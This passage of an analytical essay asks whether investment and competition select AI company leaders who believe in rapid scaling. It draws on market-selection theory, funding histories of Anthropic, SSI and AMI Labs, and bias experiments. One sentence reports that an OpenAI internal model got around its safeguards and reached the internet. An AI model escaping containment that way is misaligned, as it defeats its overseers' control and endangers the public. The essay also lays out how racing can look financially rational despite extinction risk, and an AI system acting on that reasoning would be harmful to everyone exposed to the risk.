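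The hypothesis can also fail when markets are incomplete, as all real markets are. Blume and Easley describe a case in which optimists push up an asset's price so far that accurate investors sensibly spend more now and save less, and their share of wealth shrinks as a result. In another of their examples, a misinformed investor survives because no available asset lets a better-informed one bet against him.

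Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, prove more generally that when there are fewer assets than possible outcomes, different beliefs can lead to the same trades, so trading can't separate true beliefs from false ones. For example, one investor may hold AI shares because she thinks AI is safe, and another because he thinks it is dangerous but will be very profitable first. If they buy the same shares, they earn the same return, so their returns don't show who is right about the danger. Coury and Sciubba also show that investors with false beliefs can survive in the market and influence prices.

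Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, found that lucky traders can outlast skilled ones even in complete markets, if there are enough traders with sufficiently varied beliefs. In the main example, an urn starts with one red ball and one white. In each round, someone draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see what is in the urn before every draw, so they always know the odds. Unskilled traders never look, and each keeps a fixed guess about the chance of drawing red. Together, their guesses cover every possible value.

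Over time the share of red balls settles at a level that nobody could have predicted but some unskilled traders happened to guess. Those traders end up with the wealth, and the skilled traders are left with almost none. This happens only if traders save more when they expect higher returns. Each unskilled trader expects high returns because they believe their own guess, so as a group they save more than the skilled traders.

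Prices in Massari's model still come to reflect the true odds, so an accurate market doesn't prove that its richest members have good judgment. The example may fit AI quite well, since researchers have held many firm convictions about how to build intelligent machines, and the people whose conviction worked now run companies. Some of them may have understood the problem better than everyone else, while others may have happened to hold the right view and reinvested heavily because they were sure of it.

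### Losses that never reach the people who were wrong

All these models assume that people bear the consequences of their own mistakes, but the harms that most worry critics of AI companies might fall on others.

An accident may mainly hurt other people. Suppose a careless company grows 10 percent a year faster than an equally large careful one because it spends less on precautions. If its accidents harm only outsiders, it will be 2.6 times as large as the careful company after ten years, however many accidents it causes. Lawsuits, new laws and lost customers would make the company bear some of the harm, so competition may punish ordinary safety failures quite well. But a company can't lose more than it owns. If one worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, other people would bear at least nine tenths of the loss.

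Pessimists may also have no way to profit from being right. In the crash example, A catches up because B pays her on their bet after a crash. But no insurer could pay everyone's claims after a global catastrophe. An investor can bet that an AI company's shares will fall, but can collect only if the exchange still works and money still has value. If her bet can't pay out, A spends money on protection every calm year and gets nothing back.

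If the crash in the example killed everyone, only people in histories without a crash could compare A and B, and they would always find B ahead. After ten years he would be 2.6 times as rich as A, whether the yearly chance of a crash was 1 percent or 10 percent. They therefore could not tell from B's lead which of the two had judged the danger correctly.

Company accounts also don't show how much worse destroying the world would be than going bankrupt. A company that cared only about money would regard the two as equally bad, because its shares would be worth nothing either way. Suppose it had a 10 percent chance of going bankrupt if it moved slowly and a 5 percent chance of destroying the world if it raced, with the same profits otherwise. Racing would be better financially, because the company would have a 95 percent chance of making those profits instead of 90 percent.

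People who work for a company or own its shares have more to lose than the company does. A shareholder would lose one investment if the company went bankrupt, but she would lose everything if humanity went extinct. Executives and staff would die too, and many would refuse such a gamble if they saw it in these terms. The example therefore doesn't predict what AI companies will do, but it shows that financial pressure discourages the risk of extinction no more than the risk of bankruptcy. Any restraint therefore has to come from the people involved or from the law.

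Markets punish mistakes about revenue much more reliably. Fortune (2026) reported Dario Amodei's explanation of why Anthropic bought less computing power than its growth seemed to justify. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and a data centre takes one to two years to build or reserve. If that growth continued, revenue might pass $1 trillion by the time the capacity was ready. But if Amodei bought $1 trillion of capacity and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

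Competition would therefore tend to keep in place leaders who are careful about revenue, but outsiders could learn little from those leaders' record on revenue about how well they judge the risk of a catastrophe.

### Why investors are not companies

The theorems describe investors who bet indefinitely, whether their beliefs stay fixed or they learn from results. A frontier AI company makes only a few enormous bets, and can replace its leader or change its strategy between them. The industry is also young. OpenAI is about ten years old, and in the crash example B still has a 35 percent chance of being ahead after ten years, even though he bets often and bears all his own losses.

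Research on firms gives the objection less support than research on investors does. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) discusses a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms face uncertain earnings. Owners who want the highest expected dividends take money out once a firm's reserves reach a certain level. A long enough run of losses will use up any fixed reserve, so a firm run this way almost certainly fails eventually. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting forever. After a long time, practically all the survivors are firms that didn't maximise profits.

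Survival and profit can therefore favour different behaviour, and neither is the same as being right. In another model, Blume and Easley found that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because a firm's profits depend partly on which of its rivals have capital. For example, a company that would do well when chips are cheap may fail once heavily funded rivals bid up the price, even if those rivals are making a mistake that could later ruin them too.

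Investors could prevent this by refusing to fund mistaken companies. But Blume and Easley point out that investors with false expectations may fund firms that better-informed investors would turn down, and whether those firms survive then depends on whether their investors do. The objection therefore still relies on the theorems about investors. AI investors don't meet the conditions of those theorems, because they can't trade on every kind of AI disaster and the industry they invest in has been growing severalfold a year.

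### From revenue to computing power and back

Competition might also favour rapid scaling because growth can pay for more growth. In the company post *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), explains that computing power supports research, which produces more capable models. Those models lead to better products and more customers, whose payments fund the next round of computing power.

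Her figures show the two growing together. The table gives OpenAI's computing power in gigawatts, a measure of the electricity its data centres can draw, and its annualised revenue:

| Year | Computing power | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

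Friar takes this as a sign that computing power limits revenue, and believes that OpenAI would have grown faster with more of it. The figures would look much the same if the company had bought computing power to match demand. Both explanations are probably true, since computing power and revenue can each drive growth in the other. Friar also had a commercial reason to make the case, because OpenAI relies on investors to pay for its expansion.

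Whether such a loop drives out slower companies depends on whether being behind reduces a company's growth. Suppose two equal companies both triple in size every year. If one stops growing for six months and then resumes, the other will be about 1.7 times as large, and will stay 1.7 times as large for as long as both keep tripling. But if being behind reduced the slower company's growth to two and a half times a year after the pause, perhaps because customers and investors prefer the leader, its rival would be three times as large after three years.

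Some evidence suggests that the top AI companies are extending their lead. One theme of technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, was that two AI companies would soon control most of the world's computing power. Another was that Chinese developers get less than a tenth of new computing power but also need less of it, so a company's share of the world's chips may exaggerate its lead.

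Anthropic's history is the best evidence that a smaller company can catch up. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Amodei said Anthropic's revenue reached $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to $10 billion in 2025. Based on Friar's figures for OpenAI, Anthropic went from about a twentieth of OpenAI's revenue to nearly half in two years. Anthropic was also more careful with money. Unlike OpenAI, it took in more cash than it spent in early 2026.

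But Anthropic was cautious about buying too much computing power, which is different from being cautious about building more capable models. It trained frontier models throughout those years, and by the time it prepared to go public it had signed computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Its success shows that a company can beat a bigger spender, but not that a company could hold back its models' capabilities and stay at the frontier.

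The belief that slower companies must lose remains largely untested because no frontier company has slowed down for long enough. Anthropic decided in November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, but that decision is too small and too recent to settle the matter.

Competition can also change how people behave without removing anybody. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race in pairs, and falling behind led players to develop less safely. A laboratory game has far lower stakes than a real race, and no investors or regulators. Still, if companies respond the same way, the pressure to cut corners will be strongest on whichever company is losing, even if its founders were chosen for their caution. Selection wouldn't explain that change in behaviour, because the same people would still be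 in charge.

### Being right about capability

The leaders of today's frontier companies may have won partly because they correctly bet that larger models trained with more computing power would be more capable. When Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei what had changed most in three years, Amodei replied that the underlying technology had improved at about the rate he expected. Competition could test the belief in scaling fairly well, because anyone who held it could act on it and see results within a few years. The leaders' record is therefore a good reason to take their forecasts of capability seriously.

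Competition may have selected leaders' views about danger along with their belief in scaling, without testing those views. In a hypothetical group of 100 potential founders, half expect scaling to work. Of those 50, 35 think the danger is manageable, compared with 25 of the 50 who doubt scaling, so 60 percent of the whole group thinks the danger is manageable. If scaling then works and the doubters fail, the figure rises to 70 percent among those who remain, although nothing has shown whether they are right about the danger.

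The effect can also go the other way. People who expect scaling to work may be more afraid of it, since they expect AI to become powerful sooner. If only 15 of the 50 believers in scaling thought the danger manageable, the same contest would reduce the share holding that view from 40 percent to 30 percent. This would fit Samuel Marks's impression that senior staff at AI companies are more concerned than junior ones. Competition that rewards being right about capability can therefore make an industry's leaders more or less worried, depending on which beliefs happened to go together at the start.

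The absence of a catastrophe so far also does little to settle who is right about the danger. In the crash example, five calm years are evidence for B only because he thought they were more likely than A did. But many people who fear AI expect the greatest danger to come from systems more capable than any that exist today, so they, like the optimists, expected the years up to now to pass without a catastrophe.

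## AI leaders who warn of danger and still attract capital

Several people who say AI might kill everyone have raised billions of dollars to build it. This contradicts a simple version of the selection explanation, which predicts that such people will struggle to raise money. Investors either don't screen leaders for believing AI is safe or do it very badly.

### Who warns and who reassures

In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely compared technology executives' statements about human extinction in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said publicly that AI could cause it. Among the heads of the largest technology companies, only Elon Musk had said so explicitly. When asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered "more hysterical". Jensen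 Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, likened the technology to a microwave oven. Andy Jassy of Amazon wrote to shareholders about AI's benefits but did not mention extinction.

The split had exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed a public statement on extinction risk, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told an interviewer that humanity might lose control of AI.

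Lovely made the comparison to rebut the theory that large technology companies spread fear of extinction because it serves them. If it did, the executives with the most to gain would presumably be repeating it. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the idea that investors weed out worried leaders. Apart from DeepMind, which Google owns, the specialised AI companies needed outside investors far more than Amazon or Microsoft did, so their leaders should have been calmer, but they were more alarmed.

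The most likely reason is that the two groups got their jobs in different ways. Anyone who set out to build human-level AI when most people thought the idea absurd must have expected it to become very powerful, and so had more to fear. Jassy rose by running Amazon's cloud business, and his board had little reason to ask what he thought about superintelligence. Founding an AI company may therefore select for people who are alarmed, as long as they are willing to build anyway. Lovely quotes Sam Altman as saying in June 2015, while he was co-founding OpenAI, that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be ...".

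By the autumn of 2026 the contrast was harder to see. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg pitched the accord at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping and then reportedly drafted it himself. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

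The accord doesn't show that Zuckerberg changed his mind, since an executive can agree to audits without believing extinction is possible. Lovely recounts that in 2014 Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world. At the White House, Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs confidence in the technology. He may have wanted to reassure people both times.

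Leaders of the specialised companies have meanwhile become more specific. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lovely's comparison therefore still holds for open talk about losing control of AI, but signing up to safety measures no longer distinguishes the two groups.

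### How Anthropic's founders raised money

Four of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, helped write a 2020 paper on scaling laws while at OpenAI. They found that a model's performance improves predictably as its developers make it larger and give it more data and computing power. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, says belief in these laws has driven AI companies to build ever bigger models and data centres. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he had also been working on AI's risks since 2016.

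The finding that AI performance rises predictably with spending supports both scaling AI and worrying about it. If this holds, very powerful AI will arrive once somebody spends enough, whether or not anyone has learned to control it. That prospect is alarming, but the same predictability makes an excellent pitch because it gives investors a rough idea of what their money will buy. Someone who feared AI equally but thought progress depended on unpredictable insights would have had much less to offer them.

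Anthropic's first investors included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who both also fund AI safety work. This could suggest that Anthropic attracted funding only because a few rich people shared its founders' unusual worries.

Replying to critics in an online discussion, Tallinn wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thought that without him, Anthropic would most likely have turned to venture capitalists from the start and raised as much, perhaps at a higher valuation. He believed the founders chose sympathetic investors because they didn't want the profit motive to heavily influence their early strategy. He acknowledged that such investors might have helped them recruit.

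This belief is convenient for Tallinn, since it means he did little to speed up AI. Anthropic also started before ChatGPT showed how much money a chatbot could make. But several other groups of former OpenAI employees raised venture capital easily, so he is probably right about founders this well known. In that case, their reputations got Anthropic funded, and their fears made little difference.

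Tallinn also suggested two reasons why venture capitalists tend to dismiss the risk of extinction. Outside AI, people hardly ever worry that a start-up will leave the world worse off, so investors begin with a strong presumption that it won't. Investors who are unsure whether their companies do more good than harm will also find it harder to raise a fund. If he is right, fundraising favors investors who are confident that their companies do more good than harm, even before they meet any founders.

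Another participant in the discussion, the computer engineer Wei Dai, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something that seemed likely to raise the risk, and was wary of becoming biased in the company's favour. No one can tell from a list of Anthropic's shareholders how many people refused for reasons like these.

Larger and more conventional investors followed. Kahn reports that Amazon committed $8 billion and Google invested $3 billion, and that safety helped sales because businesses want a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak their secrets. Salesforce's customers in finance and health care pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. An investor could therefore like Anthropic's safety work without sharing any of its founders' fears. But Anthropic earns nothing from a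 model it decides is too dangerous to train, even though customers pay for reliability.

Raising so much money required some compromises. In 2025 Amodei told employees that he was reluctantly seeking investment from Persian Gulf states. He wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Two months earlier, its chief executive had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that companies must improve AI more slowly. Anyone who followed the company could have known about this view before buying shares.

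### A delay and a rising share price

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted time to better protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts on human intentions and values. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

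The shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) gives the closing price as $106.45, up 15.9 percent on the day. The gain does not by itself show that investors like caution.

Other news makes that conclusion unsafe. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026), on the German financial site finanzen.net, reported a rise on those rumours almost three hours before Lotz first reported the essay. The shares had also gained about 11 percent on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

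*AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, describes a wider rally. Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4 percent, although it had not delayed anything, and the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks each rose more than 10 percent. Some investors may have wanted a bargain, since Anthropic had fallen below its offer price of $83 the week before, but the article interprets the rise partly as approval of the safety measures.

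The closing price doesn't show how much each cause contributed. The delay by itself could have cut Anthropic's value by 5 percent while everything else raised it by about 22 percent, or it could have added 5 percent while everything else added about 10 percent. The price shows only that investors didn't dislike the delay enough to cancel out the rest of the day's news.

In *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, Tangermann (2026) attributes most of the rise in Anthropic's shares to rumours that the company could break encryption. If that is right, investors bid up the shares largely because of an ability that would threaten the security of the whole internet. To an investor, a dangerous ability is also evidence that the models are powerful. This may help explain why warnings from AI leaders don't drive investors away, though it doesn't follow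 that the leaders give them to attract investment.

The delay also made little practical difference. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) discusses modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates this delay. The effect is small because research continues during the pause. Staff can keep testing ideas and improving existing models, then use what they learn when pretraining starts.

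Amodei made a second promise that the forecasters think could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving the next one. If Anthropic kept this up while AI increasingly automated its own development, the median delay would be about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all office work.

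One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Another pointed to the staff transfers, which are expensive whatever the training schedule was. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the schedule. Either way, Anthropic asked its investors to give up very little.

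### Why Amodei would slow down but not stop

Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and his reasons include all three kinds of growth-compatible belief. His strategic reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and his moral reason is that the benefits are very large. His factual reason is that it is possible to build AI safely, though he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

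He argues that AI doesn't carry a fixed chance of disaster. The danger depends on how people build it, so a careful company can lower the risk for everyone by setting an example that others have to match. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. He admits that although Anthropic has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

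A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used hypothetical numbers to illustrate a common defence of this position. If there is an 80 percent chance that things go well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance when somebody else does, then Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome if it stopped while others continued.

That arithmetic gives the same answer if the two chances are 30 and 10 percent, since Anthropic is still the better of two terrible options. Someone who relied on it alone would never stop, however dangerous AI became, as long as they trusted themselves more than their rivals. Amodei doesn't accept that conclusion, and has promised to stop if safe AI looked impossible. But the promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders come to believe, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether they should already have stopped.

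Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei "has to take this position", namely that skilled work and moderate caution can make AI safe enough, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. His argument is about what the strategy logically requires, so it leaves open whether Amodei believed this before Anthropic existed. Either way, it seems that Anthropic's chief executive can be very afraid of AI but can't conclude that the company is unable to do its work safely.

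Lifland and his colleagues, by contrast, think AI companies should pause research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal to slow down. If China were determined to race anyway, they would have the companies resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. They doubt anyone will know how to make superintelligent AI safe within a year or two. Many investors have backed people with Amodei's view, but none has yet backed a frontier company that planned to start by pausing.

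### Two companies that doubt the usual method

Investors have also funded people who disagree with Anthropic about how to build AI. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who helped remove Altman from OpenAI in 2023, co-founded Safe Superintelligence the following year. Its only stated goal is to build safe superintelligence, and it planned to sell nothing until it had done so.

The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026) reports in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* that investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital put $1 billion into the company three months after it began, at a valuation of $5 billion. Another $2 billion reportedly followed in March 2025, and the total had reached $7 billion by the summer of 2026. The company had no revenue, and only 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn.

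In July 2026, Nvidia took a stake in Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, calls the stake substantial, and press reports put it at $5 billion. SSI said the deal would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

Sutskever thinks the usual way of scaling language models is bringing diminishing returns. According to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), he sees poor generalisation as the models' main weakness. They can do extremely well on one task and then fail when the setting changes, so he wants a way of learning closer to the brain's. Yet he also said that his company now has research worth scaling, and that it could scale it with a large enough Nvidia computer.

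Nvidia could invest in Safe Superintelligence without sharing its founder's fears about AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once compared AI with a microwave oven, while Safe Superintelligence was built around the technology's dangers. The startup had mainly used Google's chips, so the deal won Nvidia a customer from a competitor, along with rare access to secret research. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the startup might soon reveal a product, so it may be becoming less willing to wait.

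The other company is AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun set up after leaving Meta. LeCun has long argued that language models will never reach human-level intelligence by learning to predict text. AMI is working on world models, systems that learn how their surroundings behave and can predict the results of an action. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026, before it had anything to sell. LeCun has dismissed fears of extinction for years, unlike the leaders who warn of it, but AMI shows that a founder can reject the central technical belief of the leading companies and still find backers.

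| Company | Founder's view of the danger | Founder's view of scaling language models | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Serious, but careful choices can make it very small | Still brings large gains | $81 billion from its listing alone |
| Safe Superintelligence | Serious enough to make safety the company's only goal | Brings diminishing returns | $7 billion, then a reported $5 billion from Nvidia |
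| AMI Labs | Manageable with the right design | Will not lead to human-level AI | About $1 billion |

### What would prove the claim wrong

One could read this table as evidence against the selection explanation. The founders disagree about how dangerous AI is and how to build it, and investors funded all of them. If investors do select founders for their beliefs, they accept a very wide range.

The other interpretation is that investors don't care what founders believe about danger or method, so long as they build more capable AI. All three founders' beliefs lead them to do that. Amodei's fears lead him to build it carefully, and Sutskever's lead him to build it without the distraction of selling products. LeCun wants to build a different kind.

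I find the second reading more persuasive as a description, but it can easily become circular.

With a little ingenuity, someone can argue that almost any belief is a reason to build something. If a defender of the claim does this every time an unusual founder raises money, "growth-compatible" comes to mean "held by somebody who got funded", and no case can count against the claim.

To test whether investors select founders who believe in rapid scaling, a researcher could collect statements that founders made before raising money, remove the names, and ask several readers what pace each statement supports: as fast as possible, slower, or not at all. The researcher would look up the funding only after the readers had answered, so that it could not influence their judgments. If equally able founders raised money equally well whatever pace they favoured, the claim that investors select for this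 belief would be wrong, at least for the funding stage.

The important question is about pace: whether a founder who wants to build frontier AI slowly, or only up to a fixed limit, can raise money on those terms. It would be trivial to show only that AI investors fund people who want to build AI, since investors in any industry fund people who want to do its work.

On a strict definition, Amodei is already a problem for the claim that investors select leaders who believe in rapid scaling, because by his own account he now rejects it, yet he has just raised $81 billion. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that Anthropic's conduct has hardly changed, citing the estimate of two or three days. But that reply implies that investors select leaders for what they do, as Stuart Russell's remark about removing chief executives suggests, and that the leaders' beliefs could vary a great deal.

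The claim that investors tolerate only beliefs that lead to building could also be proved false. One counterexample would be a frontier company that stopped all work on improving its models because its leaders thought it too dangerous to continue, while its rivals carried on, and that still kept its financing and its chief executive. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that halted for six months would probably lose its lead. A company that raised tens of billions of dollars under a binding promise never to exceed a set level of capability would be nearly as strong a counterexample.

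To test whether investors would accept a pause, a company would have to stop alone and by choice. Lotz notes that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. But a pause after an incident like that may protect investors from a bigger loss. And if every company paused together, none would fall behind, so investors' patience would be much weaker evidence that they would accept one company pausing alone.

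Evidence about the people investors turned down would also help. Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs all had celebrated scientists among their founders, and Tallinn's remark about easy money applied only to prominent people. Investors may tolerate unusual beliefs in Sutskever that they wouldn't tolerate in an unknown founder, and three famous successes aren't enough to show how often that happens.

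Anthropic may partly test investors' support for caution in January 2027, when it has to decide whether its next model is safe and secure enough to start training. If it keeps waiting while a competitor overtakes it, its shareholders will have to decide how much money they are willing to give up for the sake of caution.

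## Telling selection apart from changes of mind

Selection and changes of mind can produce the same opinions across an industry, so researchers can't tell the two apart by asking today's AI leaders what they think. Researchers need records of what these leaders thought before they ran companies and of what happened to the people who disagreed.

People also change their minds for good reasons. A researcher who doubted in 2019 that larger models would keep improving, and no longer doubts it, may simply have watched it happen. Learning from evidence is therefore a third explanation, alongside selection and self-persuasion, and each predicts something different:

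| | Selection | Self-persuasion | Learning from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who stay in their jobs | Keep their views | Drift towards what suits them | Move with the evidence, in either direction |
| When the belief formed | Before the person had a stake | After | When the evidence appeared |
| Similar people with no stake | Keep their views | Keep their views | Change about as much as insiders |
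| If caution became more profitable | Cautious people replace the present leaders | The present leaders come to favour caution | Nothing changes without new evidence |

Dates are harder to use than they look in the table. Someone who hopes to start an AI company already has a reason to believe in rapid scaling, so they can change their mind to suit the job before they have it. Comparing insiders with outsiders also has a weakness, because insiders see results that outsiders don't, and their views may differ because of that evidence rather than self-deception.

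### Measuring turnover and conversion

Suppose ten senior people at an AI company score their support for rapid scaling from 0 to 10. Five score 3 and five score 7, so the average is 5. Over the next two years, three of the low scorers leave, and people who score 7 replace them. The other two low scorers stay, and their scores rise to 5. The average is now 6.6.

Turnover accounts for 1.2 points of the rise, because three of the ten places went up by 4 points each. Conversion accounts for the other 0.4, because two people moved up by 2. The departures mattered more than the hiring, because they alone would have raised the average of the seven people left to 5.86, and the three new arrivals then raised it to 6.2.

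The geneticist George Price published a general version of this calculation in 1970, to separate natural selection from other changes in a population:

change in average score = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is a person's score at the start and Δz is how much it changes. The weight w is the number of places in the later group that trace back to that person, and w̄ is the average weight. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if people with high scores tend to have high weights. E is the average over the original group. The first term measures selection and the second measures change within individuals.

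In the example, the three leavers have a weight of 0 and the two converts have a weight of 1. New employees don't descend from anyone, but one can credit the three hires to the five original high scorers, whose view they share, giving each of the five a weight of 1.6. The first term is then 1.2 and the second is 0.4.

The same equation applies to companies. Suppose two companies have 100 staff each, with average scores of 4 and 7. If the second triples in size and its new hires also average 7, the average across all staff rises from 5.5 to 6.25, although neither company's average has changed.

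But this is only accounting, and it can count a change of mind as turnover. It would do so if the three hires had talked themselves into scaling at a previous AI company, or if someone had turned against scaling and resigned before anyone recorded the change.

The equation also doesn't show why the two converts moved, but comparing them with outsiders would help. If similar researchers at universities moved from 3 to 4 over the same two years, public evidence would explain about half of the conversion, or 0.2 points. The other 0.2 could be self-persuasion or a response to evidence that only insiders had.

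### Experiments that give people a side

Lawyers tend to overestimate their own side's chances. But Spamann (2020) points out in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that they also choose which side to work for, so their optimism might have come first. The same problem arises with AI leaders, who may have believed in rapid scaling before they took the job. Experimenters can avoid it by assigning people to sides at random, because any difference between the sides must then come from the role.

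Spamann did this with 391 law students, who took part in a mock Supreme Court argument of a real insider-trading case. Afterwards, over half of those assigned to argue for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under a fifth of those assigned to the defendant. The students who had played judges fell in between. Most of the students had known their side for 40 minutes or less. Reminding some of them that they were now giving an opinion as neutral observers had no detectable effect.

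Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, measured the bias in dollars. They gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a road accident, paired them as plaintiff and defendant, and asked them to guess what a judge had awarded. Although they rewarded accurate guesses, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average. The judge had awarded $30,560. Thirty-five percent of the pairs failed to agree a settlement within half an hour, although delay cost both sides money.

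In other pairs, the experimenters first asked each person to list the weaknesses of their own case. The gap shrank to $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of that size, and only 4 percent of these pairs failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect; they expected their opponents to show it but thought themselves immune.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively once they have a side. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated one of the original experiments and got largely similar results.

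These students had little at stake and had not chosen their side. AI leaders have far more to gain from believing in theirs, but also far more reason to get the answer right. Since being given a role seems to be enough to cause this error, people who work for organisations that oppose AI companies should be prone to it in the other direction.

The experiments also weaken the test of whether leaders' views change when incentives reverse. *Role Induced Bias in Court* found that people who had acted as prosecutors or defence counsel stayed biased after they gave up the role, even when they expected a substantial payment for accuracy. The test is therefore informative mainly when AI leaders do change their views, because those who kept them after caution became profitable might have held them all along or acquired them on the job.

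Not every finding about self-serving beliefs has held up. A well-known 2015 experiment suggested that people come to think worse of others when this excuses taking money from them. *Upset but (almost) correct* (Verrina, 2025) reports a similar experiment with more people that did not find this effect. If anything, beliefs leaned the other way. Shaya Zarkesh worries that Anthropic has a motive to think badly of its competitors. It does have that motive, but this result is a reason not to assume that the motive produced the belief.

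### Flattering memories and shared denial

An experiment lasting an hour can't show whether a bias survives years of contrary results. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied about 230 shop managers at a food and drink chain. Every quarter the chain ranked the managers, told them their rank and paid a bonus that depended on it. The median bonus was about 22 percent of base salary, so managers had good reason to take note of their rank.

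The economists asked the managers to predict their next ranking, then compared each prediction with what that manager's past results implied. By this standard, 48 percent were overconfident and 21 percent were underconfident. Experienced managers were about as overconfident as the others, although a manager who started out overconfident and judged her results honestly should have become less so after enough disappointing quarters.

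The managers' memories suggest how they kept this opinion. The best performers accurately recalled a ranking they had received about two months earlier. The others made many mistakes, mostly in their own favour, and those who remembered their results as better than they were were especially likely to make overly optimistic predictions. Huffman and his colleagues think the managers wanted to keep a good opinion of themselves, but they can't rule out other causes. For example, a manager who never considered that she might be bad at the job would not learn it from any number of results.

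AI leaders get much less feedback than shop managers. In *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, Guenzel and Malmendier (2020) note that chief executives make their largest decisions rarely and can seldom separate the effects from other influences. Founders also have to win people over, and Huffman and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people became more overconfident when they needed to impress others. If pitching to investors has the same effect, raising money could create some of the conviction that investors seem to be selecting for.

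Colleagues can also make it harder to accept bad news. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people who work on a joint project and feel pleasure or dread when they think about its future. When a warning arrives, each person can accept it or explain it away.

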